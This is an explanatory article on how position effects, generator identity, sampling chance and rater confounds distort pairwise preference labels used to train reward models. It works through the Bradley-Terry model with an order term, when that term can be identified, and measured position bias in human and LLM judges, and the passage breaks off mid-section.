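# Order effects and other confounds in pairwise preference data for reward models

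## What is a pairwise preference label, and what besides content can decide it?

A reward model scores the output of another AI system, such as a chatbot's answer or a generated video, to estimate how much people would like it. Developers then train the other system to produce outputs with higher scores, a procedure called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Reward models learn mostly from comparisons. A judge, either a human annotator or a language model, looks at two outputs for the same prompt and picks the better one. The recorded pick is a pairwise preference label, and the two outputs with their label form a preference pair.

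The label can depend on the content of the two outputs, but also on where each output appeared on the screen, which models wrote them, and chance. Developers treat it as evidence about content, for example that one answer was more accurate, clearer, or kinder than the other.

### From prompt to label

*CharacterFlywheel* (Nie, Guan and colleagues, 2026), for example, describes how Meta trained chat models for Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger. Each prompt consisted of the conversation so far and a description of the character the model plays. The team got alternative replies by sampling from a pool of models or by having a model rewrite a reply under instructions designed by experts. Annotators read the conversation and ranked the replies by how engaging they found them. The team also filtered the pairs by differences in length and number of emoji, because a reward model can come to rely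 on such surface features.

An interface has to put one output first and the other second, and an output's place in that order is its slot. Datasets rarely record the slot. The usual record is a triple of the prompt, the chosen output and the rejected output. Kobalczyk and van der Schaar (2025), in *Preference Learning for AI Alignment*, use a fuller record, (x, y, y′, ℓ), in which x is the prompt, y and y′ are the two outputs, and ℓ is 1 if the judge preferred y and 0 if the judge preferred y′. The triple has no field for the slot, so unless the team stored it elsewhere, nobody can check later whether outputs shown first were chosen more often than outputs shown second.

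Human labels are slow and expensive to collect, and they are fallible. Annotators work under instructions and time pressure, two reasonable annotators may disagree, and, as *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) warns, an annotator may reward a confident answer that is wrong. To get an AI label, a developer puts both outputs in a prompt and asks a language model which is better. This makes it easy to collect many labels. For *DIAL*, Cai, Fan and colleagues (2026) collected more than 410,000 judgments from 21 language models, covering both display orders. They caution that AI and human preferences can differ systematically even after correcting for order.

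### The Bradley-Terry model and the training loss

To turn comparisons into scores, reward modelling mostly relies on the Bradley-Terry model, which the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry presented in 1952 and which also serves to rank chess players and sports teams. It gives the probability that a judge prefers output i to output j:

P(i preferred to j) = σ(s_i − s_j), with σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

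Here s_i and s_j are the underlying scores of the two outputs. The logistic function σ, also called the sigmoid, turns any number into a probability between 0 and 1. The difference s_i − s_j is the quality gap, Δ, measured in log-odds, so a gap of 1 means odds of about 2.7 to 1 that the judge picks i.

Nobody observes the scores s. The reward model computes an estimate r for each output, and training adjusts the model's parameters to make the following loss as small as possible on average over all pairs:

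loss = −log σ(r_chosen − r_rejected)

In this formula, r_chosen is the model's score for the output the judge preferred, r_rejected is its score for the other output, and log is the natural logarithm. The loss is small when the model scores the chosen output well above the rejected one, and large when it scores the rejected one higher.

| Gap between the model's scores for A and B | Predicted probability that the judge picks A | Loss if the label says A | Loss if the label says B |
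|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 0.69 | 0.69 |
| 1 | 73% | 0.31 | 1.31 |
| 2 | 88% | 0.13 | 2.13 |
| 3 | 95% | 0.05 | 3.05 |

A label that contradicts a reward model's confident prediction produces the largest loss and has the largest effect on the model's parameters. The formula is the same whether the judge had a good reason for the choice or merely favoured the response on the left side of the screen.

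*From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) describes the whole procedure as logistic regression on reward differences. Because only differences matter, adding 5 to the score of every output for a given prompt changes no predicted probability. This is why, as Kobalczyk and van der Schaar note, preference data cannot determine the absolute level of a reward.

*The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) lists four assumptions that keep the basic formula simple: preferences are transitive (if A beats B and B beats C, then A beats C), a single number determines them, only the difference between two rewards matters, and pairs are independent, with no effects from individual annotators. It adds that these assumptions often fail in practice. An order effect violates the third assumption, because the judge's choice depends on the slot as well as on the difference in reward. The formula has no term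 for the slot, so during training any shift the slot caused can only go into the scores.

### Pointwise and pairwise reward models

The loss above belongs to a pointwise reward model, which scores one output at a time, without information about its slot. *Rethinking Visual Reasoning in Text-to-Image Reward Modeling* (2026) explains that this is justified because, under the Bradley-Terry model, a preference depends on the quality of each item separately and not on any interaction between the two. Developers can then use each score on its own, for instance to discard every image that scores below a threshold.

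A pairwise reward model reads both outputs together and says which is better. Nie and colleagues trained one of each kind, both starting from Llama 3.1 70B, an open-weight language model from Meta. For the pairwise model the loss was

loss = −[t · log σ(m) + (1 − t) · log(1 − σ(m))]

where m is the single number that the model computes from the prompt and the two replies, y₀ and y₁, and t is 1 if the annotator preferred y₀ and 0 if the annotator preferred y₁. The team assigned the better reply to either position at random. Without that step a model could reach a low loss by learning that position 0 always wins. The randomization concerns the order in which the reward model reads the replies, however. The slot that the annotator saw is a separate matter, and by the time training starts it has already had its influence on t.

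*Reading Human Preference from Looped Transformer Internal States* (2026), a corrected version of an earlier paper, shows what happens without this precaution. The earlier version reported 95.2% test accuracy for a pairwise evaluator after its second pass through the training data. The test always put the preferred reply first, and the evaluator had learned to favour the first reply. In random order, it would have scored 57.1%. Published models can also depend on order. *Alternating Reinforcement Learning for Rubric-Based Reward Modeling in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (2026) reports that RRM-7B, a pairwise reward model, scored 75.8 on an instruction-following test with the responses in their original order and 29.6 with the order reversed.

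A pointwise model scores each response separately, so the order of the responses cannot affect its scores. It can still learn from labels that an order effect has distorted.

### Four things besides content that can move the label

An order effect is a change in the judge's choice caused by an output's position rather than its content. Much of the literature calls it position bias. *FormalRewardBench* (2026), a test of how well models judge formal mathematical proofs, contains an extreme case. DeepSeek-Prover-V2-7B, a model built for theorem proving, picked the correct proof 94.9% of the time when that proof came first and 9.8% of the time when it came second. By contrast, Li, He and colleagues (2026), in *IsoVRBench*, showed human raters 64 pairs with the same video clip on both sides, and the raters called all of them ties. Identical clips are about the easiest ties to recognize, so this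 result provides little evidence about outputs that differ slightly. The raters were also free to declare a tie. When a study forces a choice between two equally good outputs, something other than content has to decide it.

Chance can also decide a label, since the same judge may answer differently when shown the same pair again in the same order. People can be inconsistent when the choice is close, and a language model usually samples its verdict from a probability distribution over possible next words. The Bradley-Terry model already allows for this variation because it predicts the probability of each verdict.

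Chance also enters earlier, through the generator, the model that wrote the output. It writes one token (a word or part of one) at a time, drawing each at random from a distribution. Corvelo Benz, Tsirtsis and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluation of Large Language Models via Coupled Token Generation*, ask the reader to imagine comparing two models without knowing that they are identical copies. On some prompts, one copy will answer correctly and the other will not, purely by chance. The label on such a pair may be right about the two texts in front of the judge, but it is misleading evidence about the two models, or about anything else that was supposed to distinguish the outputs. Corvelo Benz and colleagues therefore use two noise terms in their model, one for the draws that produce the text and one for uncertainty in the scoring.

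The label can also depend on which generator produced each output and on its settings, such as the temperature (how random the sampling is), the length limit, and the system prompt (the developer's standing instructions). These shape many properties of an output at once. For GenAI-Bench, a benchmark that compares independently generated videos, Li and colleagues found that the identities of the two generators alone predict 74.1% of the labels. Part of that is surely legitimate, since stronger generators make better videos. But the videos differ in motion, visual quality and fidelity to the prompt all at once, so the label alone can't be used to tell which of these the judge rewarded.

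### Noise, bias and confounding

Whether any of these factors does harm depends on how it is distributed across the data. The next three examples use invented numbers.

Random noise in the labels averages out over many judgments. Suppose the quality gap between two outputs is 1, so that a judge picks the better one 73% of the time and a single label has a 27% chance of being wrong. Over 100 independent judgments, the better output's share will usually be between 64% and 82%, and over 10,000, between 72% and 74%. The noise is also informative, because the 73% rate shows how large the gap is, while a judge that always picked the better output would show only the ranking.

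Collecting more labels does not average out a bias that consistently favors one output. If a judge picks the first of two equally good outputs 60% of the time, and the interface always shows output A first, A wins about 60% of the comparisons whether there are 100 labels or 100,000. The larger sample estimates that 60% more precisely, but the correct figure is 50%.

A confound is a factor that varies together with the difference under study, so its effect can be mistaken for the effect of that difference. Suppose a team wants to know whether judges prefer answers that cite sources. The answers with citations win 65% of their comparisons, but they all come from a newer model that also makes fewer mistakes. The team can't tell from this result whether the citations explain all, some or none of the advantage.

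Kobalczyk and van der Schaar describe a subtler confound, which comes from who does the judging. Medical experts ask about niche topics, so they receive answers full of jargon, and they also like such answers more than lay users do. If people rate replies to their own prompts, a reward model may learn that users in general like jargon, even though the preference comes from experts. The paper proposes adjusting for the rater's expertise, which is possible only if someone recorded it.

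Whether a factor is noise or a confound can depend on the design of the study. If the interface shuffles the slots at random, the judge's 60% habit helps A in half of the comparisons and B in the other half, so A's expected share returns to 50%. The slot is then noise for the question of whether A beats B. If the interface always puts the new model's outputs on the left, the slot is a confound, because a preference for the left produces the same labels as a preference for the new model. Analyzing those labels alone cannot separate the two preferences, since the new model never appears on the right.

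### Counterbalancing, from drug trials to search results

Counterbalancing means arranging a study so that each kind of output appears equally often in each slot. Medical researchers have long used the idea in crossover trials, in which each patient takes several treatments in turn and serves as their own control. In the simplest form, the AB/BA design, patients are randomly assigned to take A then B or B then A, as *Design, Analysis, and Reporting of Crossover Trials for Inclusion in a Meta-Analysis* explains. Randomizing the order guards against what *A note on misspecification in general linear models with correlated errors* calls a period effect, a systematic difference between treatment periods, such as one that arises because patients are recovering.

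In an invented example, drug A improves a symptom score by 10 points and drug B by 8, and whichever drug a patient takes second gets 3 extra points. Patients in the AB group, who take A first, improve by 10 on A and 11 on B, so A looks worse by 1. Patients in the BA group improve by 8 on B and 13 on A, so A looks better by 5. The average of −1 and +5 is 2, the true difference.

The period effect cancels only if it adds the same amount to both drugs and there is no carryover, which *Multivariate Analysis of Data From Crossover Clinical Trials* defines as the lingering effect of the previous treatment on the current measurement. A rough equivalent of carryover in preference labeling would be a judge remembering the first verdict when the same pair returns in reverse order. Longer sequences can repeat the same balancing. Konigorski, Ried‐Larsen and Schmid (2026), in *Digital N‐of‐1 trials and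 their application in experimental physiology*, describe single-person trials that randomize the order within blocks of two periods, which yields sequences such as ABBABA.

In 2006, Radlinski and Joachims brought this kind of balance to search engines in *Minimally Invasive Randomization for Collecting Unbiased Preferences from Clickthrough Logs*. Clicks are plentiful and easy to collect, but people click what is at the top. On the researchers' search engine for the arXiv archive of academic papers, users clicked the fifth result for only about 5% of queries, but when the fiftieth result was moved to first or second place, they clicked it more often than that. An earlier remedy treated a click as a preference for the clicked result over the results the user had skipped above it. These preferences always oppose the displayed order, so a learning algorithm could satisfy all of them by reversing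 the ranking.

Their method, FairPairs, randomly pairs the results of each query either as 1–2, 3–4 and so on, or as 2–3, 4–5 and so on with the top result left alone. The search engine then swaps the two results in each pair with a probability of one half, so no result moves by more than one place. When a user clicks the lower result of a pair, that counts as a vote for it over the one above. The method ignores clicks on the upper result, because eye-tracking studies had found that people read downwards and are less likely to look at the result just below the one they click than at the one just above it. It then compares how often users click A when it sits just below B with how often they click B when it sits just below A, so each is judged from the lower position.

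Radlinski and Joachims prove that this comparison identifies the more relevant result under two assumptions. The first is that users respond to a document's relevance and not its identity. The second is that a result's own relevance affects its chance of a click more than the relevance of the result above it does. They tested the method for about three months, on 44,399 queries and 48,976 clicks, and inserted the fiftieth result at random among the top eight. Users clicked it significantly less often in the lower place than they clicked a result from the original top five in the same place, as the theory requires. A more relevant result above made a click on the lower one slightly more likely, perhaps because a poor result led users to give up, but the effect was small enough for the second assumption to hold. The method makes the comparison between the two click rates fair, but the individual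 clicks in the log are still biased.

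## How can an order effect be separated from a difference in quality?

FairPairs can show which of two search results is more relevant, but not by how much. Measuring the quality gap between two outputs requires a model of how their positions affect the judge's choice.

### Adding the slot to the Bradley-Terry model

The statisticians Davidson and Beaver proposed such a model in 1977. Butler and Whelan (2000), in *The existence of maximum likelihood estimates in the Bradley-Terry model*, restate it for taste tests, where people may prefer a sample because it came first, and for sport, where the home team has an advantage. Being first (or at home) multiplies the odds of winning by a fixed number, which is the same for every item. On the log-odds scale the multiplication becomes an addition:

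logit P(i preferred) = Δ + ab

logit(p) = log(p / (1 − p)) converts a probability to log-odds and is the inverse of σ. Δ is the quality gap between outputs i and j. The label a is +1 if the judge sees i first and −1 if it sees i second. The order term b measures the order effect and is positive if the effect favours the first slot and negative if it favours the second.

For a hypothetical pair with Δ = 0.4, a judge who ignored the slot would pick i 59.9% of the time. A judge with b = 0.8 picks i 76.9% of the time when i comes first (log-odds 0.4 + 0.8 = 1.2) and 40.1% of the time when i comes second (log-odds 0.4 − 0.8 = −0.4). Someone who saw only the second arrangement would conclude that j is the better output.

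Half the sum of the two log-odds is the quality gap, (1.2 − 0.4) / 2 = 0.4, and half their difference is the order term, (1.2 + 0.4) / 2 = 0.8.

A single verdict in each order is not enough to calculate the log-odds. If the judge picks i both times, the observed rate is 100% in both orders, and the log-odds of 100% are infinite. A team can instead repeat each question many times. If the judge is a language model, the team may be able to read the probability from the model's internal numbers. Xu, Zeng and colleagues (2026) did this in *When Can You Debias an LLM Judge?* by comparing the values that the judge assigned to its two possible answers.

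The usual method is to fit one model to many pairs at once. According to Butler and Whelan, the best-fitting values make each item's expected number of wins, and the expected number of wins from the first slot, equal the observed numbers. Such a fit can still fail. In the plain Bradley-Terry model, if the items fall into two groups and one group won every comparison between them, the estimated gap between the groups grows without limit. *Bayesian Paired Comparison with the bpcs package* (Mattos and Ramos, 2021) avoids this with a prior, a starting assumption about plausible scores that keeps the estimates finite.

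### Averaging log-odds and averaging probabilities

A more common way to use swapped verdicts is to count how often i won over both orders together. This amounts to averaging the two probabilities, and it gives a different answer from averaging the two log-odds. For the invented pair the average is 58.5%, which corresponds to a gap of 0.34 instead of 0.4. The loss grows quickly with the order term:

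| Order term b | i wins when first | i wins when second | Mean of the two probabilities | Gap implied by that mean | Mean of the two log-odds |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 59.9% | 59.9% | 59.9% | 0.40 | 0.40 |
| 0.8 | 76.9% | 40.1% | 58.5% | 0.34 | 0.40 |
| 2 | 91.7% | 16.8% | 54.2% | 0.17 | 0.40 |

An order term of 2 is large but not fanciful, since Xu and colleagues fitted −2.4 for one of their judges, DeepSeek-chat.

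The shrinkage comes from the shape of the logistic curve, which is steep near 50% and flat near 0% and 100%. A strong order effect pushes both probabilities toward the flat parts, where a given difference in quality changes the probability very little. For a judge with b = 2, the slot determines most verdicts between similar outputs, so the verdicts contain less information about quality.

Cai and colleagues prove that the averaged probability is always closer to 50% than σ(Δ), unless the gap or the order term is zero. They also prove that averaging never reverses a preference, so if the judge's own scores favor output i, i wins more than half of the balanced verdicts. A team that only wants to know which of two outputs a judge prefers can therefore count wins over both orders, if it has enough verdicts.

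The shrinkage is uneven, which is a problem when the size of the gap matters. Consider three invented outputs, where A leads B by 1 and B leads C by 1, so A leads C by 2. For a judge with b = 2, averaging the probabilities shrinks each gap of 1 to 0.45 and the gap of 2 to 1.05. In a Bradley-Terry model, the gap from A to C has to equal the sum of the two smaller gaps, which is 0.90. No set of three scores can reproduce all three averages, so the fitted scores can only approximate them.

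Cai and colleagues show that this is the general case. Whenever b is not zero and the data include three items that the judge compared with each other, a Bradley-Terry model cannot match the order-averaged probabilities exactly, apart from special coincidences among the scores. Such a model is misspecified, meaning that no setting of its parameters gives the true probabilities, so more data does not help. Cai and colleagues therefore estimate each judge's b alongside the scores, but use only the scores in the later steps of their method.

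The practical damage may be slight, as they point out. For small b, averaging acts much like multiplying every gap by the same factor. With b = 0.8 in the example, the two smaller gaps become 0.87 each and the larger one becomes 1.78, whereas the two smaller gaps add up to 1.73. This is an error of about half a percentage point in probability. Pooling judges with very different order terms would be more serious, because the judges with strong order effects would then appear to find all the outputs nearly equal.

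### When the data can reveal the order term

Suppose a team always shows its new model's output first, against three baseline models that it never compares with each other, and the new model wins with log-odds of 1.2, 1.0 and 0.6. If the judge has no order effect, the new model leads the baselines by those amounts. But the results fit equally well with an order effect of b = 0.8 and a new model that leads the first two baselines by 0.4 and 0.2 and trails the third by 0.2. Any increase in b can be offset by an equal decrease in the new model's score without changing the predicted probabilities. In statistical terms, b is not identified, meaning that even an unlimited number of judgments from this design could not determine its value.

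Cai and colleagues give an exact test. It uses a table with one row for each kind of comparison and one column per item. Each row has +1 under i, −1 under j and 0 elsewhere, and an extra column holds the order label a. For N items, the scores and b are identified if and only if this table has rank N, which means that N of its columns are linearly independent. Equivalently, chains of comparisons must connect all the items, and no assignment of scores may produce differences that match the order column in every row. In the example, a score of 1 for the new model and 0 for each baseline does this, because the score difference and a are both 1 in every row.

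You can also check this condition by following loops of comparisons that start and end at the same item. If you add up the log-odds that each item in a loop beats the next, the scores cancel because each is added once and subtracted once. The sum is then b times the difference between the number of steps on which the judge saw the current item first and the number on which the judge saw it second. The data identify b if and only if this difference is nonzero for at least one loop.

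The comparisons between the new model and its baselines form a star, which has no loops. Repeating one comparison in the opposite order creates a loop from the new model to a baseline and back, with a count of 2. Suppose the new model's log-odds against that baseline are 1.2 when it comes first and −0.4 when it comes second. The difference, 1.6, equals 2b, so b is 0.8, and subtracting it also corrects the other two comparisons.

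Comparing two of the baselines would also work, even though no pair was swapped. In the star, the new model beat the first baseline by 0.2 more than it beat the second, so the first baseline scores 0.2 below the second. If the first baseline, shown first, then beats the second with log-odds of 0.6, the order term b must be 0.8. Any loop with an odd number of comparisons identifies b in this way, because an odd number of +1s and −1s can't add up to zero.

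A design can have many longer loops and still leave b unidentified. Suppose a team compares each of five versions of a new model with each of five versions of an old one, but always puts the new version on the left. Every loop then alternates between new and old versions, so the count is always zero.

Identification is also only a minimum requirement, because the estimate of b can still be imprecise. If a single swapped pair is judged 100 times in each order, with the rates of the running example, b is known only to within about 0.3. Every correction in the dataset then has that uncertainty, and is also affected by anything peculiar to that pair.

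### Pairs that are judged once

Data for reward models is rarely structured like a tournament. Each prompt has its own outputs, and a judge may see each pair only once. The graph of comparisons is then thousands of separate pairs, with no loops. If every text has its own score, some set of scores will fit any collection of labels, whatever the value of the order effect b.

If the team randomized the order of the outputs and recorded it, it can still calculate the first-slot win rate, the share of all verdicts that went to the output shown first. Random order makes better and worse outputs equally likely to be first, so without an order effect this rate should be 50%. The swing is how much an output's chance of winning rises when it moves from second to first, and the excess over 50% is half the average swing. If every pair resembled the running example, the rate would be 68.4% and the swing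 36.7 percentage points.

That figure is an average, and converting it into b requires knowing the gaps. With b = 0.8, the first-slot win rate would be 69.0% if all the pairs were evenly matched and 58.7% if every pair had a gap of 2. Opposite effects can also cancel out in the average. If half of the judges favour the first slot and the other half favour the second equally strongly, the rate is 50%, although the slot influenced all of them. The figure also doesn't show which individual labels would have been different in the other order.

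One way to recover more is to score the generators instead of the texts. Cai and colleagues do this on Chatbot Arena, a collection of human votes between chatbots. Their items are 20 language models, and 189 of the 190 possible pairings occur, so there are many loops. This approach assumes that each model has one score across all prompts, which is good enough for ranking models but of little use for judging whether a particular answer deserved its label.

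### Why the slot is easier to separate than length

The slot has a helpful property that most other biases lack: it can change while the texts stay exactly the same. Xu and colleagues show what happens without it. They extend the formula with a term for verbosity,

logit P(i preferred) = Δ + c(x_i − x_j) + ab

where x is 1 for an answer padded with authoritative-sounding but empty elaboration and 0 for a terse one, and c is the judge's taste for elaboration. Now add 1 to the quality score of every elaborated answer and subtract 1 from c. The predicted probability of every verdict is unchanged. The judge may like padding, or the padded answers may be better, and comparisons alone cannot decide between the two.

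Xu and colleagues also checked this on real verdicts, using 48 sets of comparisons from four language models. For each set, they varied c over a range of two units and re-fitted everything else each time. The fit did not worsen, to four decimal places, even when they increased the number of comparisons 26-fold. Their data do determine the order term, because they collected both orders of every pair.

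Any correction for length, by contrast, must use outside information. The standard statistical fix uses a prior that in effect assumes quality and length are unrelated, so it treats any part of an answer's apparent quality that varies with length as bias. Xu and colleagues built sets of answers for which this assumption was true, and on these the correction helped five biased judges find more of the best answers. In SummEval, a collection of machine-written summaries rated by humans, longer summaries had higher ratings, and the correction lowered the share of top summaries found from 52% to 43%.

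They propose a remedy similar to swapping. The team writes the same content in a terse and an elaborate version, has the judge compare them, and gives both versions a single quality score. The score then cancels, so the team can estimate c from the data. This works only if the elaboration adds nothing of value. Swapping needs no such assumption about the content because the judge reads the same words in both orders.

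Swapping the order also does not correct for length, because the longer answer is still longer in the other slot. With a majority vote across both orders, the same five judges found 61% of the best answers on average, the same share as with an uncorrected count of wins.

### If the order term varies from pair to pair

There is little reason to expect b to be the same for every comparison a judge makes, as we have assumed so far. Position may affect a judge's choice more for long answers than for short ones, or more for mathematics than for poetry.

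If the order term b differs between pairs but acts equally in both orders of the same pair, averaging the log-odds from a full swap still removes it. Suppose a pair has a gap of 0.4 and an order term of 1.4, and the judge's typical order term is 0.8. The pair's log-odds in the two orders are 1.8 and −1.0, and their mean is still 0.4. If the pair appeared only in the first order, subtracting the typical 0.8 would give 1.8 − 0.8 = 1.0, more than twice the true gap. Fitting a common b of 0.8 to both orders reduces the error but still gives a gap of about 0.30, because the fit matches total wins rather than log-odds.

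Cai and colleagues simulated this problem with ten items and four artificial judges, showing one designated item of each pair first in 75% of comparisons. They let b vary across pairs with a standard deviation of up to 1, larger than most of their judges' average order term, but fitted a single b per judge. As the variation increased, the typical error in the estimated average b rose from 0.039 to 0.114. For the version of their method that relies most on the AI judges, agreement between the estimated and true rankings, where 1 is perfect, fell from 0.978 to 0.932. That version still did better than the one that ignored order at every level of variation. However, the variation was random. If b were systematically larger for one model's outputs, the error would consistently favour or penalize that model.

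In chess, the order term may depend on the competitors. White moves first and wins more often, and strong players might exploit this better than weak ones. *Paired comparison models with strength-dependent ties and order effects* (Glickman, 2025) models White's advantage as varying with the average strength of the two players, using 24,888 games from the US Open tournaments of 2006 to 2019. In the notation used here, b was about 0.18 for two average players, who would each win 54.5% of their decisive games with White. Two evenly matched strong players would each win 55.4%.

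This difference is tiny, and the evidence for it is weak. The 95% interval for the parameter that links White's advantage to strength runs from 0.000 to 0.074. Glickman also compared versions of the model using a standard measure of fit, and the full version scored much better than one with a constant advantage. But the constant-advantage version scored worse than one with no advantage for White, which is hard to reconcile with the clear advantage in the estimates. The study is useful for preference data mainly because of the form of its model. A judge's order term could depend on the average quality of the two answers. That average is the same whichever answer comes first, so judging every pair in both orders would cancel the term.

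Swapping the order of the answers fails when the slot changes how the judge weighs their content. Suppose a judge checks the facts in the first answer and only skims the second. Answer A is accurate, which adds 1.0 to the log-odds that the judge prefers it, but only if the judge checks it. Answer B gets no credit for accuracy but reads more smoothly, which adds 0.6 in its favor in either slot. A judge who checked both answers would prefer A by 1.0 − 0.6 = 0.4.

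When A comes first, this judge notices its accuracy, and the log-odds for A are 0.4. When A comes second, the judge misses its accuracy, and the log-odds are −0.6. The mean is −0.1, so averaging the two orders favours B, the less accurate answer. An ordinary order effect with Δ = −0.1 and b = 0.5 would produce the same rates, so the two cases can't be distinguished from the rates alone.

Butler and Whelan describe a model that covers such cases by treating each sports team as two teams, one with its strength at home and the other with its strength on the road. Applied to a judge, this gives each output a score for each slot. The mean of the two log-odds is then the difference between the outputs' average scores. Whether that average is what the team meant by quality depends on how the judge reads the outputs, which can't be determined from the verdicts. An order term that varies with content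 would be a warning sign. In the invented case, b would be 0.5 for this pair, 1.0 for two answers that are both as accurate as A, and zero for two answers without that accuracy.

### Tests on real judges with one-sided display

Cai and colleagues tested how much the correction matters on real judgments, using three benchmarks with human preference labels: Chatbot Arena, MT-Bench (6 models) and PandaLM (5 models). They had verdicts in both orders, so they could discard part of the data and compare the results. One-sided data is a realistic concern, since PandaLM's original display order is one-sided.

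Cai and colleagues selected the five of their 21 judges whose verdicts on Chatbot Arena flipped most often when the order of the answers changed, including Claude Haiku 4.5 and Mistral-Small 3.2. They kept every judgment in one fixed order and only 5% of the judgments with the answers swapped. In a harsher version, they added eight artificial judges that picked the first answer 90% of the time, regardless of content. Each method then combined the AI judgments with a small number of human labels to score the models, and they measured how well these scores predicted held-out human choices.

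A simple method that pooled all the judges and ignored order did much worse with the one-sided data. Adding the artificial judges made it worse still, and also degraded a version of DIAL, Cai and colleagues' own method, without the order term. DIAL with the order term remained stable on all three benchmarks. On Chatbot Arena, it also remained stable as the share of swapped copies fell to zero. This is expected from the loop test, because 20 models with nearly every pairing present form many three-step loops, and b can be identified from any of them without swapped copies.

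The estimated order terms of the 21 judges differed in size and sign, and they broadly followed how often each judge's verdict flipped. This supports giving each judge its own b instead of using one for the whole panel. It is weaker support for a constant b within each judge. One reason is that a model can predict human rankings of 20 chatbots well while misjudging the effect of position on many individual pairs. Another is that the artificial judges behaved in exactly the way that a constant order term describes best. Cai and colleagues also removed ties before fitting (6.6% of the judgments on Chatbot Arena and 11.1% on PandaLM), and they note that ties may carry information about position if a judge declares them more often in one order than the other.

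## How strong are order effects in human preference labels?

Published studies of human annotators report small order effects or none, but few were designed to measure them. Measuring them well requires either showing the same pair in both orders or randomizing the order and recording it, and much human preference data was collected without doing either.

### A lean toward the second response

*HelpSteer2-Preference* (Wang, Bukharin and colleagues, 2024) describes an NVIDIA dataset in which the second response won slightly more often than the first. Annotators hired through Scale AI rated two responses to each prompt on several five-point scales, then compared them using six options that ran from "Response 1 is much better" to "Response 2 is much better". They could declare both responses invalid, but they could not call a tie. Three to five people judged most pairs. The team averaged the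 three most similar judgments for each pair and rounded the result to a whole number, so a pair could still end up tied at 0 if the annotators disagreed.

Response 2 won 41.6% of the pairs and Response 1 won 36.5%. Among the 7,118 pairs with a winner, Response 2 won 53.3%. Chance alone would rarely move that share more than about 1.2 points from 50%. If all of these pairs were evenly matched and the slot caused the entire excess over 50%, the order term b for the final labels would be about −0.13.

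Wang and colleagues offer two explanations. Annotators may favor the response they read last because it makes a stronger impression, which psychologists call a recency effect. Or stronger models may have written more of the second responses, in which case the annotators were right to prefer them. Because of the identification problem described in the previous section, the labels fit either explanation, or any mixture of the two, equally well. They would also fit a strong recency effect partly offset by weaker models in the second position.

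The helpfulness ratings don't show which explanation is right either. Response 2 scored higher in 39.3% of tasks and Response 1 in 33.9%, about the same lean as in the comparisons. Although annotators scored each response separately, this isn't clear support for the second explanation, because they had both responses in front of them and being read last could raise a response's helpfulness score too.

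Most of the lean (3.7 of the 5.1 points) comes from pairs in which one response was rated only "slightly better". This pattern would appear if order mainly decided close calls, or if slightly better models filled the second slot slightly more often.

Judging a sample of the pairs again with the responses in reverse order would separate the two. A team with a record of which model wrote each response could also separate them using the existing labels, by comparing pairs in which one model's response came first with pairs in which the other's did.

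Wang and colleagues think the lean is too small to affect the data's usefulness much, and they may well be right. However, their quality control could not have removed it. They dropped pairs on which the annotators disagreed, which raised a standard measure of agreement (1 is perfect, 0 is chance) from 0.489 to 0.878. Dropping these pairs removes random errors, but it can strengthen an order effect that the annotators share if they all see a pair in the same order.

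Suppose three annotators compare two equally good responses and each rates one of them "slightly better". A two-to-one split averages to a third of a point, which rounds to 0, so the pair is dropped and only unanimous pairs remain. If each annotator independently picks the second response 55% of the time, all three pick it in 16.6% of pairs and the first in 9.1%. The second response is then preferred in 65% of the remaining pairs. By the same arithmetic, a final share of 53.3% would require each annotator to pick the second response only 51.1% of the time.

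### The same pair in both orders

In *PARIKSHA*, Watts, Gumma and colleagues (2024) ran a more direct test, comparing 30 language models in ten Indian languages. Karya, a data company that employs many people from rural and marginalized communities, recruited the annotators. Working on smartphones, they saw a question and two answers without the models' names, chose A, B or a tie, and recorded a spoken reason. Three people judged each pair, and the majority decided. Each model's answers appeared equally often as A and as B.

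The team also repeated a random 10% of the comparisons, about 1,970, with the answers in reverse order. On average, more than 90% of the verdicts stayed the same. Watts and colleagues conclude that position bias was very low. They also found no overall preference for option A or option B across all the comparisons. This second result is informative because each model appeared equally often in both positions. In HelpSteer2-Preference, a preference for one position could be explained by better models appearing there.

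A rate of 90% is weaker evidence than it seems, because it depends mostly on how different the answers are. The models ranged from GPT-4o to small open models that often wrote poor text in these languages, so many of the comparisons must have been easy. The next table uses invented gaps and order terms to show what the formula from the previous section predicts for a single judge who sees a pair once in each order and cannot call a tie.

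| Quality gap Δ | Order term b | Same output both times | First slot both times | Second slot both times |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 50.0% | 25.0% | 25.0% |
| 0 | 0.5 | 47.0% | 38.7% | 14.3% |
| 1 | 0 | 60.7% | 19.7% | 19.7% |
| 1 | 0.5 | 57.8% | 30.9% | 11.4% |
| 3 | 0 | 91.0% | 4.5% | 4.5% |
| 3 | 0.5 | 89.9% | 7.4% | 2.7% |

With a gap of 3, an order term of 0.5 lowers consistency by only about one point. The last two columns show the order effect more clearly. They are equal when there is no order effect, and with b = 0.5 the first is 2.7 times the second at every gap. In general the ratio is e^(2b), because the quality gap cancels, so a study of order effects should report both columns.

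Koo, Lee and colleagues (2023) measured order bias in human judges in *Benchmarking Cognitive Biases in Large Language Models as Evaluators*. They had 75 Mechanical Turk workers judge 750 pairs of answers to 25 questions, following the procedure they used for AI judges. In that procedure, each pair appears in both orders, and a judge shows order bias by choosing the same slot both times. The rate of order bias was 0.20 for the workers and 0.32 for Vicuna, a small language model from 2023.

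Inconsistent choices alone could produce a rate of 0.20, so it can't be read as the share of human judgments that the slot decided. Koo and colleagues' baseline of simulated random choices gave 0.24 for the first slot and 0.25 for the second, and the table gives almost exactly 0.20 for a gap of 1 and no order effect. The published figure is the larger of the rates for the two slots. If the other rate was also close to 0.20, the workers were merely inconsistent, and if it was 0.10, b was about 0.35 in size. For comparison, the AI judges in *PRIMEAPE* (2026), a multilingual benchmark, chose the first slot in both orders in 15.0% of comparisons and the second in 4.2%.

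The human rate would also be hard to interpret if different workers judged the two orders of a pair. Two workers with opposite tastes can both pick the first answer based on the answers themselves, because each saw a different answer first. The workers' rankings of the models did differ a good deal, with an average overlap of 0.39 on a scale where 1 means identical rankings.

### Shuffling the answers after the vote

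*Automated Concept Discovery for LLM-as-a-Judge Preference Analysis* (Wedgwood, Yadav and Smith, 2026) compares human labels with the judgments of three language models on 27,734 pairs from three collections of human preferences. The human labels favored response B almost exactly half of the time, which looks like strong evidence that people have no order effect. The models favored it in 52.1% to 61.2% of cases.

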